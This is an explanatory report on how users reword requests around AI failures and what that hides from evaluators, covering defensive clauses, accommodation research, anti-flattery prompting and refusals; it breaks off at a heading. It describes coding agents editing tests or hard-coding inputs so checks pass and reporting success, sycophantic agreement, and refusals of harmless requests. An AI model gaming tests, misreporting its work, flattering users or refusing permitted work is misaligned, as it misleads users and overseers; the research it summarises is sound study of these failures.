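# How people reword requests to avoid AI failures, and what that hides from evaluators

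## What does it mean to reword a request around an AI system's failures?

People who use AI systems often learn where those systems fail, and they change their requests, called prompts, to avoid the failures. They do this with chatbots such as ChatGPT, which answer in text, and with agents, which are language models that can use tools to edit files or run programs on someone's behalf. The changes tend to be small, such as an added prohibition, a warning, a stock phrase or an omitted detail, and users may hardly notice making them. These changes matter to people who evaluate AI systems because much of what evaluators know comes from the prompts users wrote and how users reacted to the answers.

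Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug that makes an online shop charge for shipping on an empty basket. One of the project's tests, which are short programs that run the code and compare its output with the right answer, fails because of the bug. The agent changes the expected result in that test to the wrong charge, so every test passes, and it reports the bug fixed. The next day the developer finds the edit, restores the test and repairs the code by hand, without complaining to anyone. From then on, the developer ends every request with "do not change the tests", and the agent leaves the tests alone and repairs the code. The log, meaning the stored record of prompts and actions, now shows a success, and the only trace of the earlier failure is that instruction at the end of the prompt.

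This developer is made up, but real ones have seen the same behaviour. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) quotes one whose assistant "just casually deleted my test file" when tests were failing. The software developer ezyang, in *Respect the Spec*, complains that language models will "happily delete tests". *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls this "test-oracle tampering", a term that covers changes to tests, expected outputs and anything else that decides whether code counts as correct. It is a small case of misalignment, in the sense that the system acts against what its user asked for or meant.

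### The definition and its edges

Workaround phrasing is wording a user chooses because they expect the system to fail on the wording they would otherwise use. The developer's five words are an example of the most common form, the defensive clause, which is included in a request only to prevent an expected failure.

Rewording a request matters for evaluation when the user expects a failure, a competent human helper would not need the wording, and nobody who could repair the system hears about the failure. Without that expectation, the wording is not a workaround. If a human helper would need the same words, they are part of the task, and if somebody has reported the failure, the rewording hides much less. Logs don't record what users expect, so anyone who labels a sentence in a log as workaround phrasing is inferring why the user wrote it.

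Workarounds are most often confused with ordinary specification. "Return the dates in British format" is ordinary specification, because no helper could guess it. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the company's guide to writing prompts for its Claude models, suggests showing a prompt to a colleague who has little context. If the colleague would be confused, Claude will be too. Anthropic intends this as a way to find what a prompt lacks, but it can also identify what a prompt includes only for the AI. If a competent colleague would do the same thing without a clause, the clause is probably a workaround. One prompt in the guide explains that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud, so the answer must contain no ellipses. A colleague would need to be told that, but most colleagues would not need another reminder the guide suggests for Claude, that "it is unacceptable to remove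 or edit tests".

A programmer who finds an outdated test may be right to change it, and ezyang grants that changing the specification is occasionally correct. So the same sentence, "do not change the tests", can be a real requirement in one project and, in another, a precaution against an AI system changing tests it should leave alone.

Workarounds are harder to separate from acquired skill, and most of the evidence here doesn't distinguish them. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, interviewed 36 graduate students at a US university about their use of language models. One had listed the ingredients in their kitchen and asked for a recipe that used only those. Three times in a row, the model suggested ingredients the student didn't have. The student started writing more exact (and sometimes ruder) prompts, and after a while "got the hang of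 it". This looks more like a workaround than learning to write clearly, because the original request already specified using only those ingredients, and a friend would have understood it. But someone who learns to mention a deadline or an intended reader has picked up a skill that would also help with people.

Of the 36 students, 32 described rephrasing prompts until the answer improved, and the researchers coded 19 as doing prompt engineering, the deliberate crafting of prompts. These counts don't separate skilled prompting from working around the model's failures, and because they come from interviews, they don't measure how often students did either. Viana and colleagues also describe the work of managing a model's flaws as "essential human effort that masks system deficits". That is the claim this report examines, but they make it while discussing earlier literature on invisible labour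 and did not test it against logs.

Politeness usually isn't workaround phrasing, because the user doesn't expect a worse answer without it. The student with the recipe thanked the model and said "please" while believing that it made no difference to the answer. A user who types "please" because they think answers get worse without it is using workaround phrasing, even if they are wrong, because the definition depends on what the user expects. A phrase repeated in the untested belief that it helps is called a prompt ritual. An expectation that was once correct can also become outdated. Anthropic tells developers to delete instructions to double-check from prompts for its Claude Opus 5 model, which checks its own work without them and checks too much if they stay in.

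Some people reword a request to get what a system's maker wants it to refuse, such as help with a weapon. These attempts, usually called jailbreaks, are a separate subject with their own literature, because the system is working as its maker intended when it refuses. Rewording a harmless request to avoid a mistaken refusal does count as rewording around a failure. For example, developers who built on earlier Claude models used to write the first words of the model's reply themselves, partly to get past refusals that Anthropic itself calls unnecessary.

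People who reword requests also differ in how much they disclose about the failure. In *Tell the model not to remove tests*, Lyons added a line to Zed's system prompt, the standing text that precedes every conversation with the code editor's assistant, telling the model to "never simply remove the failing tests". This is also a defensive clause, but a software maker wrote it in response to a failure it knew about and described the change in release notes. Anthropic's guide likewise shows that the company knows its models may tamper with tests. Since the problem is already known, the developer in the opening example withholds only one more instance of it, with its circumstances, which would help show how often it happens.

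### Adjusting to the listener

People changed their words to suit listeners long before chatbots existed. Communication accommodation theory, which the social psychologist Howard Giles and others began to develop in the 1970s, deals with how speakers shift their accent, speed or vocabulary during a conversation. Accommodation means any adjustment of one's language to the partner, conscious or not. It is called convergence when the speaker's language becomes more like the partner's, and divergence when it becomes less like it. In its account of the theory, *When nonstandard meets standard* (2026) describes these shifts as unconscious ways of managing solidarity and social distance.

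A related idea is audience design, which *Talking to...uh...um...Machines* (2025) defines as the process by which speakers adjust their language to support mutual understanding, taking into account what their partner knows. A local giving directions might say "left at the church" to a tourist and "left at Dave's old place" to a neighbour. To do this, the speaker needs some picture of the listener, which researchers call a partner model. According to *The Partner Modelling Questionnaire* (2023), people start with a general picture drawn from similar partners they have met, and when it is worth the effort, they replace it with a more exact picture based on their interactions with this partner. The developer's story fits this account well, because the developer started with a general idea of what coding assistants do and replaced it with a specific belief about this one after one bad afternoon.

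The research gives some reason to expect the habit to be strong with machines. *Who Accommodates Whom?* (Chen, Guan and Jeong, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which people matched a computer's sentence structure more closely than a human's, apparently because speakers accommodate more to a partner they think has limited capacity. *What Do We See in Them?* (2021) reports the same pattern for vocabulary, and people matched the computer most when they believed it was basic. Both findings are about copying a machine's language, which is different from adding defensive clauses such as an instruction not to touch a file, even if a low opinion of the machine lies behind both.

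Researchers also disagree about how deliberate any of this is. "Design" suggests planning, but *Audience Design through Social Interaction during Group Discussion* notes that the adjustment may equally be thoughtless. Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish social motives from priming, the tendency to reuse words and structures one has just encountered. Workaround phrasing, as defined above, requires an expectation of failure, so it covers only part of accommodation and excludes unthinking adjustment. An interviewer would have trouble finding unthinking adjustment anyway, since people can't report what they don't know they do.

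### How developers find out about failures

Developers of AI systems do something close to grading a listener from the transcript, so audience design can distort their measurements. This is rarely a problem when two people talk, because nobody is grading the listener that way.

Ratings are the simplest source of feedback. Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, but *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users give such ratings. In a preference comparison, a user or a paid annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one.

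Judgements like these also go into training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before a release, the company also runs A/B tests, giving a small share of users the new model and looking at their ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers and their patterns of use.

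That update illustrates what approval can miss. Scores on OpenAI's own test sets looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, though some expert testers felt it was slightly off. The model turned out to flatter people and validate their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The fault got through because the company had no launch test for it and because people tend to reward agreement, and rewording played no part.

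Conversation logs contain more information than ratings because they include implicit feedback, which is evidence of satisfaction or dissatisfaction that a researcher reads from ordinary messages. Asking users for feedback can disrupt what they are doing, so *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) looked for implicit feedback in two existing collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. The clearest kind is pushback, where the user corrects, rejects or complains about what the system did. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), which sorts students' messages to ChatGPT into types, gives examples such as "no i mean without using boolean". The log of that conversation includes both the misreading and the correction, but if the same student puts "without using boolean" in the opening message next time, the new log will include neither.

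Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes a subtler way of reading logs at OpenAI. Language models search past conversations for places where the user's mood gets worse, then work out whether ChatGPT caused it. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain breaches of the company's published rules for model behaviour. The method relies on users reacting in some way, knowingly or not, when they are not helped, but a user who avoids the failure by rewording the request has nothing to react to.

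In user studies, researchers may watch people carry out set tasks or, as with the 36 graduate students, ask them about their habits. A benchmark involves no users, and researchers write the prompts. It is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so anyone can run different models on it and compare the results. Zhong and colleagues built theirs by changing the tests in existing coding tasks so that they contradicted the written description of what the code should do. An honest agent must fail these tests, so any pass counts as cheating. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed evaluations of this general kind alongside monitoring during training and deployment, simulated deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which testers look for bad behaviour.

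### Prevented failures and unreported ones

A failure can escape detection because the user's wording prevented it, or because it happened and the user gave no sign. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, call the second kind invisible failures and count them as 79% of the failures in a large sample of ChatGPT conversations. Their examples include confident wrong answers that the user accepts and polished work that misses what the user wanted.

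Some invented numbers show how the two differ. Suppose an agent edits the tests in 10% of bug-fixing requests when the prompt doesn't mention tests, and in 1% when the prompt forbids it. If 800 of 1,000 requests include the prohibition, the agent edits the tests 8 times in those and 20 times in the other 200, or 28 times in total. If users complain about one edit in four, the developers hear of 7. Reading the logs more carefully could reveal the other 21, but not the 72 further edits the agent would have made if none of the requests had included the prohibition. To estimate those, someone has to rerun the requests without the prohibition or find enough users who never learned to add it.

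The 2.8% rate correctly describes what happened to these users, but it doesn't accurately describe the agent. It is also of little use to newcomers, who face the 10% rate. And it would fall if more users started adding the clause, even if the agent didn't change.

One clause can produce both kinds of hidden failure. An agent that obeys "do not change the tests" can still write code that recognises the exact input a test uses and returns the expected answer, leaving the fault in place for every other input. Zhong and colleagues found models doing this, and the prohibition alone did little to prevent cheating. They compared four prompts on one set of their impossible tasks, and all four contained the sentence "DO NOT MODIFY THE TESTS". With the two loosest prompts, GPT-5 and o3, both OpenAI models of 2025, cheated in some way on more than 85% of tasks. With the strictest, which also told them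 to stop and explain if a test looked wrong, the rates fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. The researchers made these tasks impossible on purpose, so the percentages don't show how often models cheat in everyday work. They do mean that the clean success in the opening example could be a real repair or a fake one, and that someone would have to read the code to know which.

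## Do people talk to AI systems differently from how they talk to people?

People write differently to AI systems than to other people, as they would if they reworded requests because they expected the systems to fail. But most of the differences researchers have measured are in manners and grammar, and people have reasons to drop "please" with a chatbot other than expecting a bad answer.

### Blunter messages with the same content

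In *Mind the Gap*, Zhang and Yu (2025) compared customer service messages written to human agents with those written to chatbots. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher on politeness and formality, 5.3% higher on grammar and 1.4% higher on variety of vocabulary. Scores for useful detail, clarity of the request and strength of emotion differed by less than 1%, which could easily be chance.

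The similar scores for detail and clarity matter more to the question of workarounds than the politeness gap does. Workarounds usually add something to a request, such as a prohibition or a detail that a human agent would have worked out alone. If customers were adding much of this for chatbots, those messages should have scored higher on detail or clarity. They scored only 0.5% higher on each, which is far from significant. This is only weak evidence that customers weren't using workarounds, because a five-point scale is crude and one short clause might not change the score.

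Zhang and Yu suggest that customers see chatbots as less socially sensitive or less able to interpret nuance, but they didn't ask any customers what they believed. Someone who thinks a chatbot has no feelings can skip the courtesies, but someone who thinks it misses nuance should spell things out, and the scores show no sign of that. A customer who types something like "paris next month. flights hotels?" (Zhang and Yu's example of the terse style) seems to trust the chatbot to understand a request with very little detail.

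The study has serious limits. The data are private, so outsiders can't check them. Zhang and Yu give only relative differences, so a gap of 14.5% could mean scores of 4.0 and 3.5, or 2.3 and 2.0. They don't report checking the model's scores against those of human readers. They also describe the messages to chatbots as shorter, although length wasn't one of the six qualities. Because the messages come from ordinary customer service, customers who reached a person may have had different problems from those who reached a chatbot.

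A 2024 study by Ulrich Gnewuch and colleagues, cited by Zhang and Yu, partly avoids that last problem. It examined customer service that mixed bots with people, where the company either disclosed or concealed the human involvement. Customers who knew humans were involved wrote longer messages and more complex sentences, mainly because they cared what impression they made. That explanation doesn't require customers to expect the bot to fail.

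Zhang and Yu also tested whether the change of style hurts a model trained on conversations between people. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, to identify what a customer wanted from their first message. They trained it on 13,000 messages to human agents and tested it on 1,357 real messages to chatbots. Then they had Claude rewrite the training messages in two other styles, one terse and ungrammatical, the other very formal. Compared with training on the original messages, training on only the terse versions lowered accuracy by 2.6%, and training on only the formal versions lowered it by 1.8%. Training on all three sets together raised it by 2.9%.

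The terse set did worst, which is odd because it was supposed to imitate how people write to chatbots. Zhang and Yu conclude that a model needs to be trained on many styles. That may be right, but the combined set also had three times as many examples as any of the others, and they don't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. In a last test, they kept the model unchanged and rewrote the customers' blunt messages to resemble messages to human agents. Accuracy fell by 1.9%. This result doesn't suggest that customers would have done better by writing to the chatbot as they write to a person, although the rewriting may have lost some clues to what they wanted.

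People generally seem to be blunt with chatbots. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) sorts 250,000 conversations by the user's tone and finds that 81.5% were blunt, meaning terse commands or requests with nothing to soften them, while 5.6% were polite and 0.9% were rude. There is no matching figure for conversations between people, and many messages between colleagues would also count as blunt. But *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people reserve softened, indirect requests for other people, which is consistent with their bluntness toward chatbots.

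### What people say about their own messages

Unlike scores like these, interviews can show why people wrote what they did, at least for motives they notice. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) reports interviews with computer science students who had worked with what they took to be a human tutor and an AI tutor. Nine participants described being more social with the human. Seven said they were more explicit with the AI, because they expected a human to infer what they needed and keep more of the context in mind. One gave the AI "more details so I get a better answer out of it", thinking that a human would be less likely to "mess up" without them.

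This is very close to workaround phrasing. The student writes the longer message because they expect the AI, but not a human, to fail on the shorter one. Nobody reading the log would know this, because the extra details would look like part of a careful student's description of a problem.

Another student in the same study did the reverse, feeling they had to organise their thoughts before speaking to the human but expecting the AI to do that for them. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026), which asked people to compare working with a human partner and with a chatbot, reports similarly mixed experiences. One participant was "more strict, detailed with the LLM" and less afraid of being direct. Another found that the chatbot inferred what to do from the request.

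The numbers of people are small, and researchers in both studies asked them outright how their behaviour had differed, which encourages people to find a difference. Still, the interviews could be consistent with the flat scores for detail in customer service, because the average may hardly move if some people spell out more for a machine and others leave more for it to work out. The settings also differ. A tutoring session gives a student many chances to see the tutor misunderstand, while Zhang and Yu looked only at the start of the conversation.

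### Copying the other side's words

Much of the research on how people adjust to chatbots is about convergence towards the chatbot's language. Researchers often measure it by checking whether people use a kind of word more often just after their partner has used it. Suppose 20% of a user's messages contain "we", but 24% do when the chatbot's previous message contained "we". The user's convergence score for that word is 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04. In general, for a speaker B replying to a partner A, and a class of words t:

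convergence of B to A on t = P(B uses t, given that A just used t) − P(B uses t)

A score of zero means the partner's choice made no difference, and a negative score means B moved away from it. The words are usually function words, such as pronouns, articles and negations, because people choose them without much thought and they depend less on the topic than nouns do.

In *Detecting Bot-Generated Text by Characterizing Linguistic Accommodation in Human-Bot Interactions*, Bhatt and Rios (2021) scored linguistic accommodation in conversations with research chatbots that predate ChatGPT. People accommodated the bots differently from how they accommodated humans, above all in pronouns. The difference was consistent enough to help a program recognise conversations with bots. When the researchers tested the program on a different collection of conversations from the one it had learned from, the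 human's accommodation was a better clue than the bot's, though neither was very good.

Bhatt and Rios give two explanations. The first is that the bots often made no sense. In one exchange, a bot asks for the user's hair colour, which they have already discussed. The user repeats that it is black, and the bot replies "I know the feeling." The user answers "What?", which echoes nothing the bot said. The second explanation is that people were testing the bots, for instance by asking whether they were robots. So the failures did change how people wrote, but mostly by causing confused replies afterwards, which stay in the log where an evaluator can find them.

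The difference between how people talk to AI systems and how they talk to people mostly disappears with ChatGPT. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) analysed WildChat conversations in eight languages, all with the older ChatGPT models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For comparison, it used two English collections of conversations between people, one of everyday dialogues for language learners and one of technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. Convergence scores measure how much speakers match their partner's language. On function words, English-speaking ChatGPT users had an average score of .035, compared with .036 in the everyday dialogues and about .02 in the support chats. On common nouns, the ChatGPT users scored .141 and the people talking to people scored between .10 and .13.

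ChatGPT copied its users far more than they copied it. It scored .068 on function words and .442 on nouns, and it copied more than its users did in all eight languages. Blevins suggests that fluency explains the change since Bhatt and Rios. On this view, once a system writes coherently enough, people fall into the unconscious habits of ordinary conversation, whatever the partner is. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody has tested it by varying only a bot's fluency.

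The one exception was negations, words like "not" and "never". ChatGPT users converged on them with a score of .081, while the scores for conversations between people were indistinguishable from zero. The score measures how much more often users wrote negations right after the model had written one, not how often they wrote prohibitions such as "do not change the tests". A prohibition in the first message of a conversation wouldn't affect the user's score, because there is no earlier message to converge on. Blevins thinks the users' score may result from the model's own heavy copying of negations (.213).

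The finding that people accommodate chatbots about as much as they accommodate each other also rests on English alone, because both collections of human conversation are in English. For the other seven languages, Blevins can say only that the model converges more than its users. WildChat users are unusual too. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) points out that they know in advance that others will see their chats, and that nearly 95% of them have only one conversation in the collection. Users with a single conversation have had little chance, at least in that collection, to learn where the system fails and adjust their next request.

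Users' wording seems to become more like the model's within a single conversation. Chen and colleagues followed 1,319 long WildChat conversations with GPT-4o and found that users' function words grew slightly more similar to the model's from one message to the next, mainly in the use of "I" and "you". The model adapted 1.8 times as strongly overall, but mostly in its first reply. The change in users' wording is tiny, and their similarity to the model rose in only 50.2% of the conversations. Part of it may not be a response to the model, because people also say "I" less over the course of a phone call with a stranger. GPT-4o rarely says "I", so users who say it less as a conversation goes on will sound more like the model even if they aren't responding to it.

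*Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026) found that a chatbot's tone made almost no difference to how people wrote to it. In the experiment, 312 people tried to find an embassy on a map with help from NAVI, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4.1. About half got a warm, encouraging version and the rest got a curt one. The two groups' messages were about equally long, and the researchers found no sign that people took on the overall style or positive vocabulary of the version they were talking to. More people found the embassy with the friendly version (about 76%) than with the curt one (62%).

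A finer analysis did find links between NAVI's words and the participants' words in 15 of 37 categories, and the link for numbers was among the strongest. But when the task is to walk four blocks west, both sides will talk about numbers whether or not either is adapting to the other's language. The task was also limited to eight minutes, and Derner and colleagues don't claim that the result would hold over weeks of use.

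Another reason not to read this as evidence against workarounds is that both versions of NAVI had instructions to withhold certain details unless the user asked, such as which of several churches was the right one. If participants learned to question NAVI more carefully than they would a passer-by, both groups would have learned to do so, and comparing the groups would not reveal it.

Convergence scores also miss workarounds. A developer could echo a coding agent's pronouns as often as they echo a colleague's and still end every request to the agent with "do not change the tests". Most convergence is itself too automatic to count as a workaround.

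### When the machine accepts only its own words

Testing whether people change their words to avoid failures requires controlling the failures. Ostrand, Ferreira and Piorkowski (2023) did this in *Rapid Lexical Alignment to a Conversational Agent* with 120 students at the University of California San Diego. Each student worked with a simulated agent to order supplies for a company. In each of six rounds, the agent named eight new items, and the student picked each one out of a set of pictures. They then swapped roles, and the student typed the names of the same eight items for the agent to order.

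Twenty-three of the items had two acceptable names, one more common than the other, such as "couch" and "sofa". The agent always used the less common one. The groups, each of 30 students, differed in how the agent reacted when a student typed the common name. Nobody told the students the rule, so they had to learn it from the error messages that appeared when an order failed. A control group skipped the first half of each round, so they never saw the agent's words.

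| Group | What happened when a student typed the common name | How often students used the agent's word |
|---|---|---|
| Control (never saw the agent's words) | Not part of the comparison | 21.7% |
| Lenient | The agent always understood | 66.5% |
| Random | The agent understood half the time | 72.2% |
| Strict | The agent never understood | 76.4% |

Most of the effect came from just seeing the agent's word. Students in the lenient group could say "couch" just as well as "sofa", but they still used the agent's words three times as often as the control group. Ostrand and colleagues think that people expect a machine to understand very little, so they choose safe words from the start. But people also adopt each other's names for things, and the experiment had no group with a human partner, so it doesn't show how much of the effect is specific to machines.

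The researchers also argue that priming alone doesn't explain the copying. On average, seven other items came between seeing the agent's word and having to name the same thing. They add that priming alone would have led all three groups to copy equally, because they had all seen the same words. The second argument is good, but it applies only to the differences between the groups, which are small.

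The strict group used the agent's words 9.9 percentage points more often than the lenient group. The two groups differed only in whether the other word would fail, so this is the closest thing to experimental evidence that people deliberately reword around a machine's failures, though it isn't strong evidence. The difference was statistically significant over the whole session but not within any third of it, and the random group didn't differ significantly from either of the others. The researchers also didn't ask the students whether they had meant to change their words, so their intent is inferred from how they responded to the errors.

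The results also give a rough estimate of how much such adjustment can hide. The strict agent accepted only its own word for each of these items, so it succeeded on 76.4% of them. Students in the control group, who used whatever word came to mind, chose that word only 21.7% of the time, so the strict agent would have failed on nearly four in five of their orders. An evaluator with only the strict group's log would see an agent that usually worked and would have little idea how poor its vocabulary was. Most of the adjustment didn't depend on errors, since the lenient group adjusted nearly as much without any pressure. Convergence can therefore make a system look better than it is, even when users aren't trying to work around anything.

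### Saying less to better models

Any current language model knows that a couch is a sofa, so this adjustment is no longer necessary. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) makes the more general point that when earlier experiments found that people copied computers more than they copied humans, the participants were thinking of unsophisticated systems. If people copy because they think the machine is a poor listener, they should do it less as their opinion of machines improves. The similar scores that Blevins found for ChatGPT users and for people talking to each other fit this prediction.

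Some evidence also suggests that people now spell out less of what they want. *How to Do Things with Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 English prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from ChatGPT conversations that users had made public with the share button. Two AI models labelled the prompts, and the researchers checked and corrected the labels. Among prompts that asked for a task rather than asked a question, the proportion that named the task fell from 62.9% to 48.0%. In the rest, the user might paste in an essay without saying what to do with it, or write "to English" instead of "translate this to English".

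Some of the drop in requests that name the task comes from follow-up messages like "Continue", which rarely need to name one and which made up a slightly larger part of the 2025 sample. But the share also fell among the first messages of conversations, from 67.6% to 55.4%. Politeness markers fell too, from 16.2% of requests to 10.9%. This may partly be because requests in the form of a question became much rarer, since the researchers counted "could you" as a politeness marker. Sentence fragments and bare pasted text made up a larger share of requests.

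Šekrst and Karlić conclude that users have come to rely on the system to work out what they mean. If so, users are doing almost the opposite of workaround phrasing, since they leave words out because they expect the system to succeed without them. Ordinary users would also need fewer workarounds than they used to, at least for failures where the system doesn't understand what they want.

Šekrst and Karlić note that their data can't show whether anyone changed their habits. Many more people used ChatGPT in 2025 than in 2023, and the newcomers may have written shorter prompts from the beginning. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to separate the two explanations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) does this for users of Bing Copilot and WildChat, but it mainly tracks what people use chatbots for and covers little about how they word their requests. Its closest finding to a change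 in manners is a very small decline in small talk, which was already rare, in several groups of users.

Shared conversations are also an unrepresentative sample, because people tend to share exchanges that went well or were funny. They are less likely to share a three-word prompt that produced a useless answer, so the collection probably makes short prompts look more successful than they are. This wouldn't by itself explain a change between 2023 and 2025 unless people's reasons for sharing also changed.

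The labels have no category for prohibitions or warnings, which matter most for workarounds. The closest are prompts that combine a question with an order about the answer, such as "Does measurement require two? Limit your answer to yes or no". There were 7 of these in 2023 and 11 in 2025. Users might add the order because they are tired of long answers or because they want a yes or a no, but with so few cases the reason hardly matters. A user could stop naming the task because the model always infers it, but keep adding "don't make anything up" because the model still sometimes does.

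People who take a special interest in prompts may be moving in the opposite direction from the general public. Šekrst and Karlić found this in a preliminary sample of prompts from Reddit's r/ChatGPT forum, where users exchange prompting techniques. They give no figures for this sample, and a prompt that someone posts for others to admire is probably more elaborate than what the same person normally types. But it makes sense that the two groups would differ. Someone who gives an agent an hour of work on their files has more reason to write down in advance everything it should not do, because they have much more to lose from a misunderstanding than someone who wants a paragraph translated, who can see from the answer whether the model interpreted the request correctly and ask again in a few seconds if it didn't.

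## What do people tell chatbots to head off bad answers, and does it help?

Leaving out the answer they hope for is the method with the strongest evidence among those people use to head off bad answers from chatbots. In several experiments, models agreed with people more when people stated a view than when they asked a neutral question. Rudeness, threats and offers of money make little difference on average, although many people believe they work. The evidence on disclaimers and phrases such as "do not make things up" is more indirect.

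### Refusals of harmless requests

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and the models sometimes refuse harmless requests that look similar. A user who expects this may explain why they are asking, or mention a job in which the question is normal. Such an explanation isn't always a workaround for the model's failings, since a pharmacist would also want to know why a stranger was asking about poisons.

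Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested how models respond when told the user's purpose. The researchers used GPT-4o to write 45 requests that look harmless, each with an innocent motive and a malicious one. A request for classic jokes, for example, could come from a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or from someone who wanted to turn the jokes against a particular group. The researchers gave the requests to nine models from 2024 and 2025 with no motive, with the innocent one and with the malicious one. The models often answered in full when the motive was innocent and gave various kinds of refusal when it was malicious. They refused more overall on another 440 requests, which looked harmful but had an innocent explanation, and the motive still affected how they refused.

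A stated purpose does affect how models respond, so an honest disclaimer might work. But the clearest contrast in these results is between innocent and malicious motives, while a user deciding whether to add a disclaimer needs to know how an innocent motive compares with no motive. The motives were also unusually clear, because the researchers kept only those on which at least five of six human annotators agreed. A hurried half-sentence from a real user might have less effect.

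The same researchers also studied how people react to different styles of refusal. They recruited 480 people in the United States, and each made two requests to each of four simulated chatbots, for a total of 3,840 ratings. Participants read the motive they were supposed to have, then saw an answer that GPT-4o had written in advance. The answers came in five styles:

- a flat refusal, such as "I can't answer that"
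- a refusal with a reason
- a refusal that offered help with a safer topic
- partial compliance, meaning a vague, general answer that never says it is holding anything back
- a full answer

Participants rated each answer on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness and transparency, and for how much it frustrated them. They liked full answers best, even when imagining a malicious motive. Flat refusals lowered the ratings most, and partial compliance lowered them less than half as much. Refusals with a reason or an alternative fell in between. Whether the answer matched the participant's expectations affected the ratings most, and the imagined motive had almost no effect.

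Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance for this reason, and note that current models rarely use it. But if the request was harmless, someone who would have known to explain themselves after a flat refusal may take a vague answer to mean that the chatbot doesn't know much about the subject. The experiment can't show whether this happens, because participants couldn't reply or ask again.

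It also doesn't show how people word their own requests. Anthropic describes developers who worked around unnecessary refusals by writing the start of the model's reply themselves, but that relies on a technical feature for programmers. This evidence doesn't establish how often ordinary users mention a profession or a purpose only to avoid a refusal.

### Flattery

Users' efforts to avoid flattery are much better documented. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model siding with the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. It is common enough to be worth guarding against. On his blog, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic study that used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier found it in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38%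 of those about spirituality.

Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the r/ChatGPT forum from the second half of 2025. They estimate from keyword counts that about 8% of the discussions dealt with custom prompts or instructions against flattery. This figure can't be applied to ChatGPT users in general, because the researchers found the posts by searching for 73 words related to flattery on a forum for people who like to discuss ChatGPT. By the same method, about 10% of the discussions expressed positive feelings about flattery or similar behaviour, so some users wouldn't want to avoid it.

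In the posts, some users describe putting a standing request in ChatGPT's settings, for instance to challenge their faulty reasoning. Others ask directly for their weak points and blind spots, or write in a cold, technical tone so that the chatbot won't feel like a friend. Some get ChatGPT to write the instructions against flattery, while others don't reword anything and just skim past the compliments. One user reported that instructions beginning with "Be" worked better than those beginning with "You are", and another that ChatGPT responds better to being told what to do than what not to do. Noshin and colleagues recorded these beliefs but didn't test them.

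Several users recommended hiding the answer they wanted. One wrote that if you mention feeling unwell after eating a banana and ask whether bananas are an allergen, ChatGPT will lean towards an allergy, so it is better to ask about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas in general. The general question probably does produce a more balanced answer, but it leaves out the symptom, which is the most important thing a doctor would want to know.

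People can only guard against flattery that they notice. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people pairs of chatbot answers, one manipulative and one neutral, and only 17 recognised excessive flattery as manipulation. When interviewers asked how users might protect themselves from various kinds of manipulation, some participants suggested asking the chatbot for "just the facts, no extra promotion or flattery". One said that if a chatbot recommended products, they would tell it they weren't interested in buying anything. Others thought there was little a user could do. The participants suggested these requests in an interview that drew their attention to the problem, and they may not type them at home.

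#### Leaving out the preferred answer

Experiments support the advice to ask neutral questions. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, varied how a user put a point to a model. Models were substantially more sycophantic when the user made a statement than when they asked a question. Sycophancy also rose steadily as the user sounded more certain, and it was stronger when the view was in the first person. Turning the user's statements into questions before the model answered reduced sycophancy more reliably than telling the model not to be sycophantic. In principle, software could do this automatically, so that users didn't have to learn it.

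The most current evidence is in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026), which covers 106 models released up to October 2026. Parikh asked the models yes-or-no questions about 20 personal decisions, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow, and asked about both options so that a model's preference for one would cancel out. Stating a choice before the question, as in "I've settled on Luna," raised agreement by an average of 24 percentage points. Agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models. Neither name is wrong, so agreeing isn't a mistake in any one case, but a model that endorses whichever name the user has settled on doesn't help them choose.

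Hiding a correct opinion can also make a chatbot's answers to factual questions less accurate. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) put 42,000 factual questions to 14 open models, which anyone can download. The user suggested a correct answer, a wrong answer or none. Every model was most accurate when the user's suggestion was correct and least accurate when it was wrong. Withholding a guess therefore protects users who are mistaken but deprives those who are right of a small advantage, and users who need to ask don't know which group they are in.

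The most damaging wording in that study treated the opinion as shared: "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, accuracy fell from about 57% to 28%. A user might write "we" to be friendly, without knowing that it can affect the answer.

#### Sounding unsure

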